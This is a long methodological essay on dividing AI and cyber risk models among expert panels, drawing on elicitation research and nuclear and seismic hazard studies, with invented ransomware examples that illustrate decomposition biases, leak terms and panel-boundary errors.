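Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found no such benefit. Their participants gave five points of a probability distribution for quantities from almanacs. Some estimated the quantity directly, some estimated parts that the experimenters had chosen, and some devised their own parts and their own way of combining them. Neither kind of splitting significantly changed the accuracy of people's middle estimates or how well their distributions matched the truth. But direct estimates tended to be too low, while split estimates tended to be too high. When people estimated directly, the true value was often above the level they had given only a 1% chance of being exceeded. When they split the quantity,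 such surprises were often at the low end.

This reversal matters to a modeler who compares a coarse estimate with a fine one. The fine estimate may be higher because the split brought in knowledge that the coarse estimate missed, or because splitting itself raises estimates. The experts' own impressions can't settle which explanation is right. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants in the study by Henrion and colleagues said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole.

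Both of those studies concerned quantities. *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) is the closest match to a chain of conditional probabilities. Thirty-six people without training in forecasting judged the probability of real-world events, including compound events such as "A and B both happen". The researchers also asked for the chance of one event and the chance of the other given the first, and multiplied the answers. The products were no better calibrated than people's direct judgments of the compound event, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. So a modeler who asks one group of untrained people about a short chain can't expect to gain accuracy by splitting it. The results also favor asking for probabilities rather than odds, since 29 of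 the 36 participants were better calibrated that way.

Whether splitting helps seems to depend on whether the person answering has a feel for quantities of that size, rather than on whether the quantity is a sum of money or a probability. The yearly damage of $20 million has eight digits, and a 5% chance of success isn't extreme, but the number of digits depends on the unit, as MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge. In thousands of dollars, the same damage has five digits, and a loss economist would find it unremarkable in either form. Very small probabilities could cause the same trouble as very large counts. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an American's one in 100 million chance of dying of botulism next year, but they didn't test any such case. Their work therefore doesn't show whether splitting helps in models of rare catastrophes, where the final probability may be tiny and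 each step is a more ordinary number.

They suggest trying the questions on about 20 people first. If the answers about the parts, or the totals recomposed from them, vary more than the direct answers, the modeler should ask for the total directly. The test is useful but incomplete, because people who share a bias can agree closely on a wrong number.

Splitting did make people a little less confident, though they were still far too confident. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, those who answered directly expected 38.9% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% did. Those who answered in parts expected 32.6% to, and 9.0% did.

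### Splitting a question among different specialists

None of these experiments asked specialists from different disciplines to each answer the part of a question in their own field. Typically the same person, often a student, estimated everything. SaferAI cites the experiments to support dividing its cyber models, but they test whether splitting a question helps one person answer it, not whether it helps to bring in several people with different expertise.

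That second benefit could be much larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generalist's direct estimate has a log variance of 1.44, and her answers to three narrower questions would each have a log standard deviation of 0.8. Even if her errors were independent, splitting would give a variance of 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so she should stay with the direct question. If three specialists answer the same questions with a standard deviation of 0.4 each, the variance is 0.48 with independent errors, or about 0.77 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The estimate improves because splitting lets the modeler put each question to someone better informed.

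A mixed panel might do as well as separate specialists. If the tester, the analyst and the insurer estimated yearly damage together with a standard deviation of 0.8, the variance would be 0.64. That is lower than the variance from separate specialists when their errors are correlated, but higher when they aren't. Nobody has run this comparison, so the decomposition experiments don't show which structure is better. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that using different experts for different parts might make splitting more useful, but they didn't test it.

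Students' results may also not carry over to specialists at all. *Formal Expert Judgement* (Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin, 2005) describes studies by Mullin in 1986 with experts on electromagnetic fields and hydrology. When these experts answered questions from their own field, they gathered information, looked for sources of uncertainty and built models. They were much less careful with general knowledge questions. An expert who builds a model before answering has already split the question in whatever way suits her knowledge. The modeler's split might then add nothing or be worse than hers.

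Guidance on expert elicitation has also been cautious about decomposition. *Review of SEE guidelines* compares 16 sets of instructions for structured expert elicitation published between 1990 and 2018. Five offer decomposition as an option for making the task easier, and none recommends it as a rule.

### Why a list of causes raises the total

Splitting a node into alternative causes creates a distortion that can occur even when nobody multiplies anything. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, a person weighs the support, or felt strength of evidence, for a hypothesis against the support for its alternative:

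judged probability = support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative).

Listing the ways something could happen brings more evidence to mind and raises support for it. Suppose a panel is judging whether an attacker gains a foothold, and its support is 2 for success and 6 for failure (invented numbers). The judged probability is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The modeler then lists unpatched software, deceptive email and stolen passwords, and the panel's support for them is 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Support for success is now 3, and the probability rises to 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. If the modeler instead lists the ways an attack could fail, and support for failure grows from 6 to 8, the probability falls to 20%. In both cases the estimate changes even though the panel has learned nothing new.

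Tversky and Koehler report experiments that confirm the main predictions, including that the judged probabilities of the parts usually add up to more than the judged probability of the whole. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies, so a modeler could ask in how many of 100 attacks the criminals get in through stolen passwords, instead of asking for the probability. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the parts sometimes added up to more than the whole and sometimes to less.

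The theory also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. The coarse answer of 25% may be too low because the panel forgot about stolen passwords, and the list corrected that mistake. Or the list may have made three minor routes seem important. The modeler can, however, avoid giving one side of a question more detail than the other. People who study attacks will usually build a model that lists many ways an attack can succeed and treats failure as whatever remains, and support theory predicts that this will raise the estimates of success.

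### Causes missing from the list

A list can also lower an estimate by leaving things out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had branches for faults such as a defective ignition or fuel system, for vandalism, and for "all other problems". In one comparison, car mechanics divided 100 imagined cases of a car that wouldn't start among the branches. Some saw the full diagram, while others saw one without three of the main branches.

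The mechanics with the shorter diagram should have moved all the cases belonging to the missing branches into "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what the diagram left out. Adding detail to the branches had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made the problem it covered seem more important. This finding is more useful to a modeler than most of the decomposition experiments, because the mechanics were specialists answering a question from their daily work.

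*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people's probability estimates for the "all other" branch stay too low. People may not think of causes missing from the diagram, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that the diagram includes everything important. The explanations call for different remedies. If experts don't think of missing causes, the modeler should have them list causes themselves before they see the model's list. If they trust the diagram too much, the modeler should tell them that it is incomplete.

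Omitting a branch can do more damage in a risk model than in the car experiment. The mechanics had to account for all 100 failures, so they counted the cases from a missing branch under the remaining ones. When panels give a separate probability for each listed route and the modeler combines them, the total leaves out any unlisted route.

### Calculating a leak term

The leak term is meant to put such routes back. Suppose two listed routes lead to a foothold, with invented probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and that they work independently. The attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. A separate panel, asked the coarse question about a foothold by any means, says 0.40. If the modeler believes the coarse answer, other routes must account for the difference. With a leak probability *L*, which also works independently,

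1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − *L*) = 0.40,

which gives *L* = 0.17. The leak is larger than the gap of 0.12 between the two answers because some attackers who could have used an unlisted route would have got in through a listed one anyway.

*Probability elicitation for belief networks* (Renooij, 2001) describes this kind of rule as a way to reduce the number of questions. If a node has five possible causes that are each present or absent, an expert would otherwise have to judge it for all 32 combinations. Under the rule, the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of causes. The rule assumes that the causes don't interact, which is wrong if, for example, a deceptive email works much better on a network with unpatched software.

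The leak of 0.17 is also less certain than it looks, because any error in the other three numbers changes it. If the coarse panel had said 0.30, the leak would be 0.03, and if it had said 0.50, the leak would be 0.31. An answer below 0.28 would require a negative leak, which is impossible, so it would mean that the panels disagree about the routes already listed. The two distortions above also tend to make the leak too small. People usually judge a coarse description to be less likely than its parts combined, which lowers the coarse estimate relative to the listed routes and so reduces the leak. Asking experts directly about "all other routes" avoids the calculation but also tends to give too low an answer, because of the neglect that Fischhoff and colleagues found.

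The position of the leak also matters. Some criminals buy an administrator's password, so they skip both the foothold and the second step, gaining administrator rights. A leak added to the foothold node doesn't represent them, because in the model they would still have to gain those rights. The leak that represents them has to enter the pathway after the second step.

Finally, the leak can change when the attackers have an AI system. Suppose the system raises the probabilities for the two listed routes from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.1 to 0.15. If the leak stays at 0.17, the chance of a foothold rises from 0.40 to about 0.50. If the system helps with unlisted routes as much as with listed ones, the leak rises to 0.25 and the chance of a foothold to about 0.55. A modeler who calculates the leak from attacks without AI and then keeps it fixed assumes that AI doesn't help attackers with unlisted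 routes.

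## What each boundary between panels costs

A specialist may judge her own step better than a generalist would, but the modeler then has to combine estimates from people who may never have spoken to each other. If one panel learns another's result without an important detail, the overall risk estimate can be wrong even though each panel knows its own subject well.

### The condition for a sound boundary

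A boundary is sound if, once the downstream panel knows the interface variable, nothing else that happened upstream would change its answer. If *I* is the interface variable, *U* is everything else upstream and *D* is the event that the downstream panel judges, the condition is

P(*D* | *I*, *U*) = P(*D* | *I*).

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Upstream events can still affect *D*, but only through *I*. Suppose an insurer has to price a successful ransomware attack, and the interface variable is the amount of data encrypted. If a given amount of encrypted data costs a firm the same whether the criminals came in by email or through unpatched software, the insurer can ignore the route. But criminals who get into a firm's email may also read its letters to the bank and learn how large a ransom it can afford, in which case the insurer needs to know the route.

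A finer model doesn't necessarily have more boundaries between panels. Dividing the penetration testers' part of the pathway into three steps adds nodes but no boundaries, because the same panel judges all three. The testers still have to answer conditional questions, but they know from their own work what sort of attack reaches the third step.

### How a shared cause breaks a boundary

In this invented example, an attack has two steps, and a different panel judges each step. One attacker in five is skilled, and an attacker's chance of succeeding at each step depends only on skill.

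| Attackers | Share of all attackers | Chance of passing the first step | Chance of passing the second step | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Others | 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All | 100% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Each panel considers attackers in general and reports a 0.26 probability of passing its step. The modeler multiplies the two answers and gets 0.068, but the true probability of passing both steps is 0.17, two and a half times as high. The second panel should have reported the probability given success at the first step, which is 0.17 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.65. The first step stops most of the unskilled attackers, so the skilled share rises from 20% of those who start to 69% of those who get through.

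A third step of the same kind would make the error worse. Multiplying three answers of 0.26 gives 0.018, while the true figure is 0.147. Unlike the errors in the earlier formula for a product, this one arises even though each panel accurately answered the question it had in mind, so larger panels wouldn't help.

Wording the question correctly solves only part of the problem. To work out 0.65, the second panel has to know how common skilled attackers are and how each kind of attacker fares at the first step, and those are matters for the first panel. Incident responders are the one exception, because they mostly see attackers who have already got past the early steps, so their records already reflect the filtering. If they report how often those attackers went on to succeed, their answer will be close to 0.65, even if they haven't thought about skill.

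A new AI system can make those records misleading. Suppose it raises the unskilled attackers' chance of passing the first step from 0.1 to 0.5 and helps nobody with the second. The overall chance of passing the first step rises from 0.26 to 0.58, and the chance of passing both rises from 0.17 to 0.20. More unskilled attackers now reach the second step, so only 35% of those who reach it pass, down from 65%. If responders kept their estimate at 65% because the system doesn't help with their step, the product would be 0.38, and the model would show AI more than doubling the attackers' success rate when the true increase is about 19%.

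Including attackers' skill in the information passed between the panels fixes this. The second panel then gives two answers, 0.9 for skilled attackers and 0.1 for the rest, and both remain correct however AI changes the first step.

### What panels deliver and what they agree on first

*Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) gives the most complete theory of how to combine such panels. An integrating decision support system takes judgments from several panels, each of which may have its own model, and calculates how well different policies would do. The theory was developed partly because the modules of a European system for nuclear emergencies passed one another average values and left out the uncertainty.

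A panel that passes only an average to the next panel can badly mislead it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attackers stay hidden in a firm's network for 1 day and half for 19 days, and that each firm keeps 14 days of backups. Half of the attacked firms then have no clean copy of their data, but insurers who were told only the average, 10 days, could conclude that they all have one.

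Smith and colleagues imagine a single person, the "supraBayesian", who adopts each panel's beliefs about its own subject and combines them by the rules of probability. For each policy, a panel gives her only the distribution of its own variables, or a summary of it, for each relevant combination of values of the upstream variables they depend on. The panel must also be able to defend its numbers to an auditor.

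To add up separate losses, the person combining the panels' estimates needs only each panel's average. To multiply probabilities, they also need to know whether the panels' uncertainties are related. Suppose two panels each think the probability of their step, given success at any earlier step, is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, so each reports an average of 0.5. If their uncertainties are independent, the expected product is 0.25. If both probabilities depend on whether the same leaked tool works, both are 0.3 or both are 0.7, and the expected product is 0.29. In that case, a simulation that draws the two values independently will give about 0.25 instead of 0.29 and understate the uncertainty in the result.

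Before anyone supplies a number, the panels and the users have to agree on which policies the system will compare, such as releasing an AI system with or without a certain safeguard, and on how to value the outcomes. They also have to agree on the structure, meaning which variables describe the process and which of them depend on which. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) adds that each panel defers to the others on their subjects, adopting both their reasoning and their evaluations.

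Smith and colleagues call a system adequate if the supraBayesian can calculate one unambiguous score for each policy from what the panels deliver. The two answers of 0.26 fail this test because, if we know only that 26% of attackers would pass the first step and 26% would pass the second, the share who would pass both could be anything from zero to 26%. A system is sound if it is adequate and the supraBayesian can adopt all the panels' beliefs as her own without contradiction. It is distributed if she can work from beliefs that each panel has formed and updated by itself.

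Agreeing on the structure late makes the panels' work harder to combine. Smith and colleagues warn that there may be no valid way to combine the outputs of panels that built their models separately. Even a valid way may be hard to compute. Matzkevich and Abramson, in *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks*, studied how to merge Bayesian networks that several experts had drawn independently. They found that most operations on the diagrams are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. They conclude that a modeler has to rely on rules of thumb.

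### When panels can update their answers separately

Panels' answers will change as evidence comes in, and it would be convenient if each panel could revise its own part without consulting the others. Smith and colleagues prove that an adequate system stays sound and distributed under four conditions. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Condition | What has to be true | How ransomware panels could break it |
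|---|---|---|
| Delegable | Everyone shares the relevant evidence, or the panel whose subject it concerns has it | Analysts read on a criminal forum about a way around a common backup product and don't tell the testers |
| Separately informed | A panel's evidence about its own quantities doesn't also bear on another panel's | Analysts use a count of victims, which depends on the number of attempts and also on the chance of success |
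| Cutting | No panel has used evidence that another panel would want for its own quantities | Insurers take the damage from a case file that also shows how the attackers got in |
| Commonly separated | Given what everyone knows, learning one panel's quantities wouldn't change anyone's view of another's | If criminals prove more skilled than anyone thought, several steps become more likely together |

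The conditions are sufficient, but Smith and colleagues stress that they don't hold automatically, so the panels have to consider whether each is believable in their case. A clear causal direction helps, which should favor a model that follows a pathway from hazard to harm. Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018) point out in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* that a hidden cause shared by several panels' models can break the second condition. They add that milder conditions are enough if the system only has to support a formal decision analysis.

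Both papers use an example about poisoned food to show what happens when panels divide up evidence they should have read together. One panel judges whether a food has become poisonous, the other judges the checks meant to protect the public, and the public is exposed if two particular outcomes coincide. In a sample of 100 units, each outcome occurs 50 times. Each panel sees only its own total and estimates a probability of 0.5, so multiplying the two estimates gives 0.25. But the two outcomes occur together in only five units, so anyone who saw the whole table would put the probability of exposure at about 0.05. Multiplying makes the estimated risk five times too high here, whereas it made the estimate too low in the example of the skilled attackers. A modeler therefore can't correct for a bad boundary by always adjusting the estimate in the same direction.

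A related problem is that two panels can't revise their answers separately once there is evidence about their combined result. In the earlier ransomware model, 2,000 attempts with a 5% chance of success gave 100 successful attacks a year. Suppose a reliable register also shows 100. If the testers then raise their estimate of the chance of success to 10%, the analysts have to cut their estimate of the number of attempts to 1,000 to match the register.

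The remedy is an agreed rule about which evidence may enter the system, like the standards medical reviewers use to decide which trials to count. Under this rule, the modeler would keep the register out of both panels' estimates. Smith and colleagues suggest using excluded evidence to check the results, so the modeler could still compare the model's total with the register. Excluding the register is a real loss for ransomware, where successful attacks leave more of a record than failed ones. A single panel that estimated the yearly number of successful attacks could use the register directly.

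### Building a model from modules

Mahoney and Laskey (1996), in *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*, describe the same difficulty from the model builders' perspective. They were building linked Bayesian networks to help military analysts identify units on a battlefield. Most of the networks had a hundred or more variables, and the whole system was going to have thousands.

They require a module to be both semantically and formally separable. Semantic separability means that an expert finds the module meaningful and can think about it at a natural level of detail. Formal separability means that the modules together make one complete and consistent probability model. A modeler who divides a pathway by occupation attends to the first requirement but may neglect the second. In the example of the skilled attackers, each step makes sense to the panel that judges it, but knowing only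 that an attacker passed the first step isn't enough to connect the steps.

While Mahoney and Laskey worked on one module, they represented the others with stubs, or simple placeholders. For example, a single variable with two values, suitable or unsuitable terrain, stood in for a whole terrain database. A risk modeler can use this method before recruiting all the panels. She could show the testers a rough version of the damage node, with one damage figure for a stolen database and another for encrypted backups, and ask whether their part of the model shows which of the two has happened. If it doesn't, she has found a fault in the boundary after only one conversation.

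Laskey and Mahoney's later *Network Fragments* (1997) treats a model as a collection of small reusable networks. *Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks* explains how they connect. A variable is either "resident" in a fragment or an "input" to it, and the fragment where it is resident should hold the information needed to define its distribution. This suggests that each variable should belong to one panel. *Where the Bee Sucks* (2022), which applies the theory of integrating systems to the decline of pollinators, gives the example of two panels that both need a forecast of the oil price. A third panel should make the forecast, and the first two should give their answers conditional on it. In an AI risk model, fixing the AI system's capability level in every question has the same effect, but only for that one shared cause.

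Mahoney and Laskey also had the experts review all the definitions, independence assumptions and probabilities in a module. This review was particularly important with several experts, and it showed Mahoney and Laskey that they needed a central store of definitions. They expected well-designed modules to be largely independent of one another given what passes between them, but insisted that someone verify this independence.

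### The price of a better interface

In the skilled-attacker example, the repair raises the number of answers needed from two to five. Someone has to supply the share of attackers who are skilled, and each of the two panels has to answer once for skilled attackers and once for the others.

The number grows quickly along a chain. Suppose three panels each supply one probability, and the modeler decides they need more than a plain "yes" at each boundary. The first panel should say whether the attackers reach one computer on the network, several, or the main servers. The second should say whether they encrypt little of the data, most of it, or everything including the backups. The third judges whether the firm loses more than a week's trade.

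| Panel | Numbers with a plain "yes" at each boundary | Numbers with three states at each boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | Three probabilities that add up to 1, so two settle the third |
| Second | 1 | 6 | Two numbers for each of the three states it receives |
| Third | 1 | 3 | One number for each of the three states it receives |
| Total | 3 | 11 | |

With *s* states at both boundaries, the panels must provide *s*² + *s* − 1 numbers in total, or 29 for five states. Most of the increase falls on the middle panel, because it has to work from one detailed description and produce another. If the panels also answer for five levels of AI capability, the 11 numbers needed with three states become 55, compared with 15 for the plain version.

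Some of these answers may be unnecessary. If one of the three states at each boundary means that the defenders have stopped the attack, no panel has to assess what happens next, and the total falls from 11 to 8. Smith and colleagues allow panels to include such known zeros in the structure they agree on at the start. Adding a second variable to the same boundary increases the total. If the downstream panel needs to know both access and skill, each with three levels, it has to answer for nine combinations, some of which its members may never have seen.

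The modeler can instead remove the boundary by asking one panel about both steps together. In the skilled-attacker example, testers who had followed attacks from start to finish could report 0.17 directly, without estimating anyone's skill. That replaces five answers with one, but the single answer doesn't show why the figure is 0.17, which matters if AI is likely to change one step but not the other.

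### How the number of boundaries grows

A model with *n* panels has *n* − 1 boundaries if each panel passes its result only to the next, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 if every pair interacts. Three panels therefore have 2 or 3 boundaries, and six have 5 or 15.

Many pathways that look like chains have extra connections. The ransomware model runs from analysts to testers to insurers, but criminals choose their targets partly by what they expect to earn, so the size of the loss also affects the number of attempts. Adding a fourth panel creates one more boundary in a true chain, but three if the new panel's subject affects everyone else's.

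At each boundary, two panels can define an event differently or count the same safeguard twice. For example, testers may lower their estimate of the chance of success because many firms have good backups, and insurers may lower their estimate of the damage for the same reason. If each boundary had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of such a mistake going unnoticed, independently of the others, a model with 5 boundaries would have a 41% chance of containing at least one unnoticed mistake, and a model with 15 would have a 79% chance.

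*Where the Bee Sucks* recommends starting with the simplest arrangement of panels and refining it during the work. This is sensible for an AI risk model too, because it is easier to split a panel's subject when the need appears than to find which of 15 boundaries has distorted the total.

### When no one answers every node

In a model divided among panels, no person has a view of the whole pathway. Leonelli and colleagues accept this in large systems, where the fields are so different that nobody could realistically "own" all the probabilities. The supraBayesian holds that overall view in the mathematics, but she can't notice that a result looks absurd.

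Panels that check only their own work may not notice either. Smith and colleagues ask what should happen if the data contradict the agreed structure even though every component performs well, which they call a challenging issue. They suggest comparing the system's predictions with what happens after people act on them. That could work for ransomware, which has many attacks a year, but it would help little with a rare catastrophe.

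A boundary between panels also removes the modeler's choice of when to average the experts' answers. If the same people answer every node, the modeler can average the answers at each node and multiply the averages, or multiply each person's answers and average the totals. Suppose expert A gives two steps probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8, and expert B gives them 0.2 and 0.2. Averaging first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying first gives 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. If A had said 0.8 and 0.2, and B the reverse, averaging first would still give 0.25, but multiplying first would give 0.16. The gap between the two methods depends on whether people who give high answers at one node also give high answers at the next.

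*Combining Experts* (Baker and Olaleye, 2013) found that averaging first leads to smaller errors, with less variance, than averaging last. The two methods could be quite close on average in the paper's simulation, but with data from real experts the difference could be significant for individual decisions. Olaleye's thesis, *Effects of Different Methods of Aggregation of Probabilities* (2013), attributes the disadvantage of averaging last to a systematic error, though it found that averaging last sometimes comes closer by chance. The thesis also applied both methods to experts' estimates for solar power, carbon capture and nuclear technology, and found that averaging first was better for choosing which research to fund.

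With separate panels, the modeler has to average the answers to each question before combining them. No expert answers another panel's question, so there are no personal totals to average. This restriction is good news, because averaging personal totals is usually the worse method.

Whether averaging first is better depends on why the experts disagree. The thesis's simulation starts from a true probability and adds errors, including one that each expert repeats across answers. If A's answers are high because A habitually overestimates, multiplying them compounds the error, and averaging first is better. But the experts may instead disagree because A believes that criminals have obtained a powerful AI system and B believes that they haven't. If each is equally likely to be right, and each has judged the steps correctly given that belief, the probability of passing both steps is 0.34. In that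 case, averaging first discards the shared cause, just as the two panels did when they each reported 0.26.

The modeler can't tell from separate panels which of these is happening, because the pattern appears only when the same person answers several nodes. She could therefore also ask a few people to answer every node, even if the model uses only the specialists' numbers. If the people who give high answers for the first step also give high answers for the second, she can ask them why. A reason such as "they already have the tool" identifies a variable that the interface has left out.

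## How nuclear, seismic and food-security models were divided among disciplines

Modelers of reactor accidents, earthquakes and food supplies were dividing their models among expert panels long before AI risk models existed. They handled the boundaries between panels in different ways, and some of their fixes took years.

### Grouping accidents before passing them on

NUREG-1150 is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. It models an accident in stages, from the equipment failures that damage the reactor core, through the strain on the containment building, to the escape of radioactive material and the harm outside the plant. Engineers who analyze plant systems estimated how often the core would be damaged. Specialists in molten fuel, concrete structures and the chemistry of radioactive material analyzed the stages that followed.

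The analysts relied on plant records and computer codes where they could. They set up panels only for issues that those sources left in doubt, such as what happens inside the reactor vessel as the fuel melts, or how much pressure the containment can withstand.

Far more sequences of failures can damage a reactor core than the next group of specialists could consider one by one, so the analysts sorted them into "plant damage states". Sequences belonged to the same state if they left the plant in a similar condition for the next stage, for example with similar pressure in the reactor and the same safety systems still working. Similar groupings connected the later stages.

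This is a practical way to draw a sound boundary, because the downstream specialists decide what the groups must distinguish. For example, if high pressure makes the containment more likely to fail, the containment panel can give separate answers for high and low pressure, much as the second panel in the ransomware example had to for skilled and unskilled attackers.

Within an issue, the experts could divide the question as they liked. They prepared their own analyses, discussed them with the rest of the panel and then gave their probabilities in interviews. The project's analysts put each expert's parts back together and combined the results across the panel. One expert on hydrogen explosions might estimate the amount of gas and then the pressure from burning it, while another might start from experiments on whole explosions. The model used only each expert's final pressure. But experts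 who divide a question differently can't easily compare their intermediate answers, so it is harder to find out why their final answers differ.

Critics of earlier uses of expert opinion had asked for more diverse experts, training in probability and fuller documentation, and the final procedure included all three. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* calls this procedure one of the study's major contributions. The paper was written partly at Sandia National Laboratories, which carried out much of the study.

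### Asking for quantities that someone could measure

A second nuclear project covered what happens after radioactive material leaves the plant. The European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission each had a computer code that calculates the consequences of an accident, COSYMA and MACCS respectively. In earlier versions, the developers had supplied most of the uncertainty ranges themselves, although the inputs came from many sciences. The two commissions instead recruited expert panels for each part of the material's pathway (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000, *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*).

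| Panel | Experts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the radioactive cloud | 8 | 77 |
| Deposition on the ground | 8 | 87 |
| Deposited material and the doses from it | 10 | 505 |
| Food chain: animals | 9 | 80 |
| Food chain: plants and soil | 6 | 244 |
| Doses from material inside the body | 9 | 332 |
| Early health effects | 10 | 489 |
| Late health effects | 10 | 106 |
| Countermeasures (European Commission only) | 10 | 111 |

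A physical quantity or a described situation linked one panel's work to another's. The panel on late health effects, for example, estimated how many people would die of leukemia within 40 years of receiving a stated dose of radiation in one minute. Its members didn't need to know which reactor had failed or which way the wind had blown, because those facts affected their estimate only through the dose.

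In this project, Goossens and colleagues strictly limited their questions to quantities that someone could, at least in principle, measure in an experiment. They did this because many of a code's inputs are constants from a formula fitted to data, and experts may disagree about what such a constant means or reject the formula altogether. The experts didn't have to know the codes or believe in their models. Simola and colleagues give this rule along with another from the same research group, which is to word the question to match how the expert holds the knowledge. They add that experts may find it extremely difficult to give an uncertainty range for a probability, so a question about the result of an experiment works better.

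Someone then has to turn the answers into the numbers that the code needs. Suppose a code calculates the width of a radioactive cloud with the formula

width = *a* × distance*ᵇ*,

where distance is in kilometers. An atmospheric scientist has seen clouds spread but has never seen an *a* or a *b*. Asked about the width, she says 100 meters at 1 kilometer and 600 meters at 10 kilometers (invented figures). The analyst can work out that *a* is 100 and *b* is about 0.78.

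The experts gave three values for each quantity: one they thought the truth had a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and one it had a 95% chance of falling below. The analyst then uses probabilistic inversion to find a joint distribution for *a* and *b* that reproduces those ranges when the formula turns it back into widths. One way is to draw thousands of pairs of *a* and *b*, calculate the widths for each pair, and weight the pairs so that the weighted widths match the panel's answers. The result also shows how *a* and *b* depend on each other, which the scientist could hardly have stated directly.

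The panel can therefore keep its own vocabulary without changing the model's structure. Two codes with different formulas can use the same answers, which remain useful if a developer later replaces a formula.

The translation can also expose a bad formula. If the scientist adds that the cloud is 2,000 meters wide at 100 kilometers, no choice of *a* and *b* fits all three answers, because the constants that match her first two give 3,600 meters. If the analyst had asked her for *a* and *b* directly, she could have supplied two numbers and nobody would have noticed the problem.

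The rule couldn't make the panels agree. On the leukemia question, the middle estimates were close together, but two of the eight experts who answered gave very low lower limits, which determined the lower limit for the whole panel. For a quantity that describes how material on the ground gets back into the air, the panel's combined range covered a factor of more than 10,000. Goossens and colleagues attribute such wide ranges to giving every expert equal weight. A narrow range, though, may come from shared data rather than better knowledge. Experts on late health effects mostly agreed on their middle estimates because they all used data on the Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, and the panel on early effects used survivor data too. An error in those data could affect both panels and look like agreement.

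In *Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke and Goossens (1999) turned the experience into a guide for other projects. Following it takes considerable work. In the original study, the experts had 6 to 10 weeks to prepare, and each then worked through the questions with two interviewers, one who knew the subject and one who knew probability.

### Counting the same variation twice

For an earthquake to damage a power plant, a fault has to slip, the shaking has to travel through rock, and the soil under the plant has to pass it on. Seismologists who study faults, ground-motion specialists, and soil engineers each know one part of this process. Projects usually organize these experts by following the American guidelines of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which define four levels of study. At Level 4, the most demanding, several experts or teams each build their own model of the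 same subject, and a facilitator challenges and combines the models.

The PEGASOS project applied Level 4 to Switzerland's four nuclear plant sites. It began with a request from the Swiss nuclear regulator, as Studer explains in *Site Amplification Studies for NPP Sites in Switzerland*. Four teams of three experts described where earthquakes could occur, how often they could occur and how large they could be. A second group estimated the shaking each earthquake would cause in rock at each site, and a third estimated how the soil would change it. Separate specialists calculated the final hazard.

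The first results, in 2004, were so uncertain that the plant operators paid for a refinement, which ran from 2008 to 2013. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports the refinement in detail, including the trouble at the boundary between rock and soil.

Ground-motion specialists use equations fitted to recordings from many places. Each equation predicts the typical shaking for an earthquake of a given size at a given distance, and the scatter around it. Some of the scatter arises because sites with the same average wave speed in the top 30 meters are identical in the equation but still shake differently. The soil panel also had to allow for uncertainty about how its own site would behave, so if the ground-motion panel used the traditional scatter, the model included differences between sites twice.

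In this invented and simplified example, shaking at any one station has a standard deviation of 0.55 on the natural log scale, and station averages have a standard deviation of 0.35. The soil panel's uncertainty about its own site also has a standard deviation of 0.35 until boreholes reduce it to 0.2. The variances of independent quantities add, as in the earlier formula for a product.

| What the model combines | Standard deviation | Chance of shaking over four times the typical level |
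|---|---|---|
| One-station scatter and site uncertainty | 0.65 | 1.7% |
| Traditional scatter and site uncertainty | 0.74 | 3.1% |
| One-station scatter and site uncertainty, after boreholes | 0.59 | 0.9% |
| Traditional scatter and site uncertainty, after boreholes | 0.68 | 2.1% |

Double counting almost doubles the chance of severe shaking, even though neither panel has made a mistake in its own subject. It also hides most of the benefit of the boreholes, since the faulty model gives a higher risk after drilling than the correct model gave before.

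The refinement project fixed this by having the ground-motion panel use "single-station" scatter, which measures how recordings at one station vary around that station's own average. Only the soil panel then had to account for uncertainty about the soil's average behavior. Soil response also varies from one earthquake to the next, and the ground-motion figures still included some of that variation, so the soil panel agreed to add only the excess. The experts favored the single-station approach at a workshop in December 2008 but left the detailed division to later meetings.

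PEGASOS used one generic type of rock as the interface for all four plants. The refinement project used new measurements to define the interface separately for each site, at different depths and with wave speeds from 1,100 to 2,500 meters per second. This described the sites better, but nobody could directly compare the new rock results with the old ones, or one site's results with another's.

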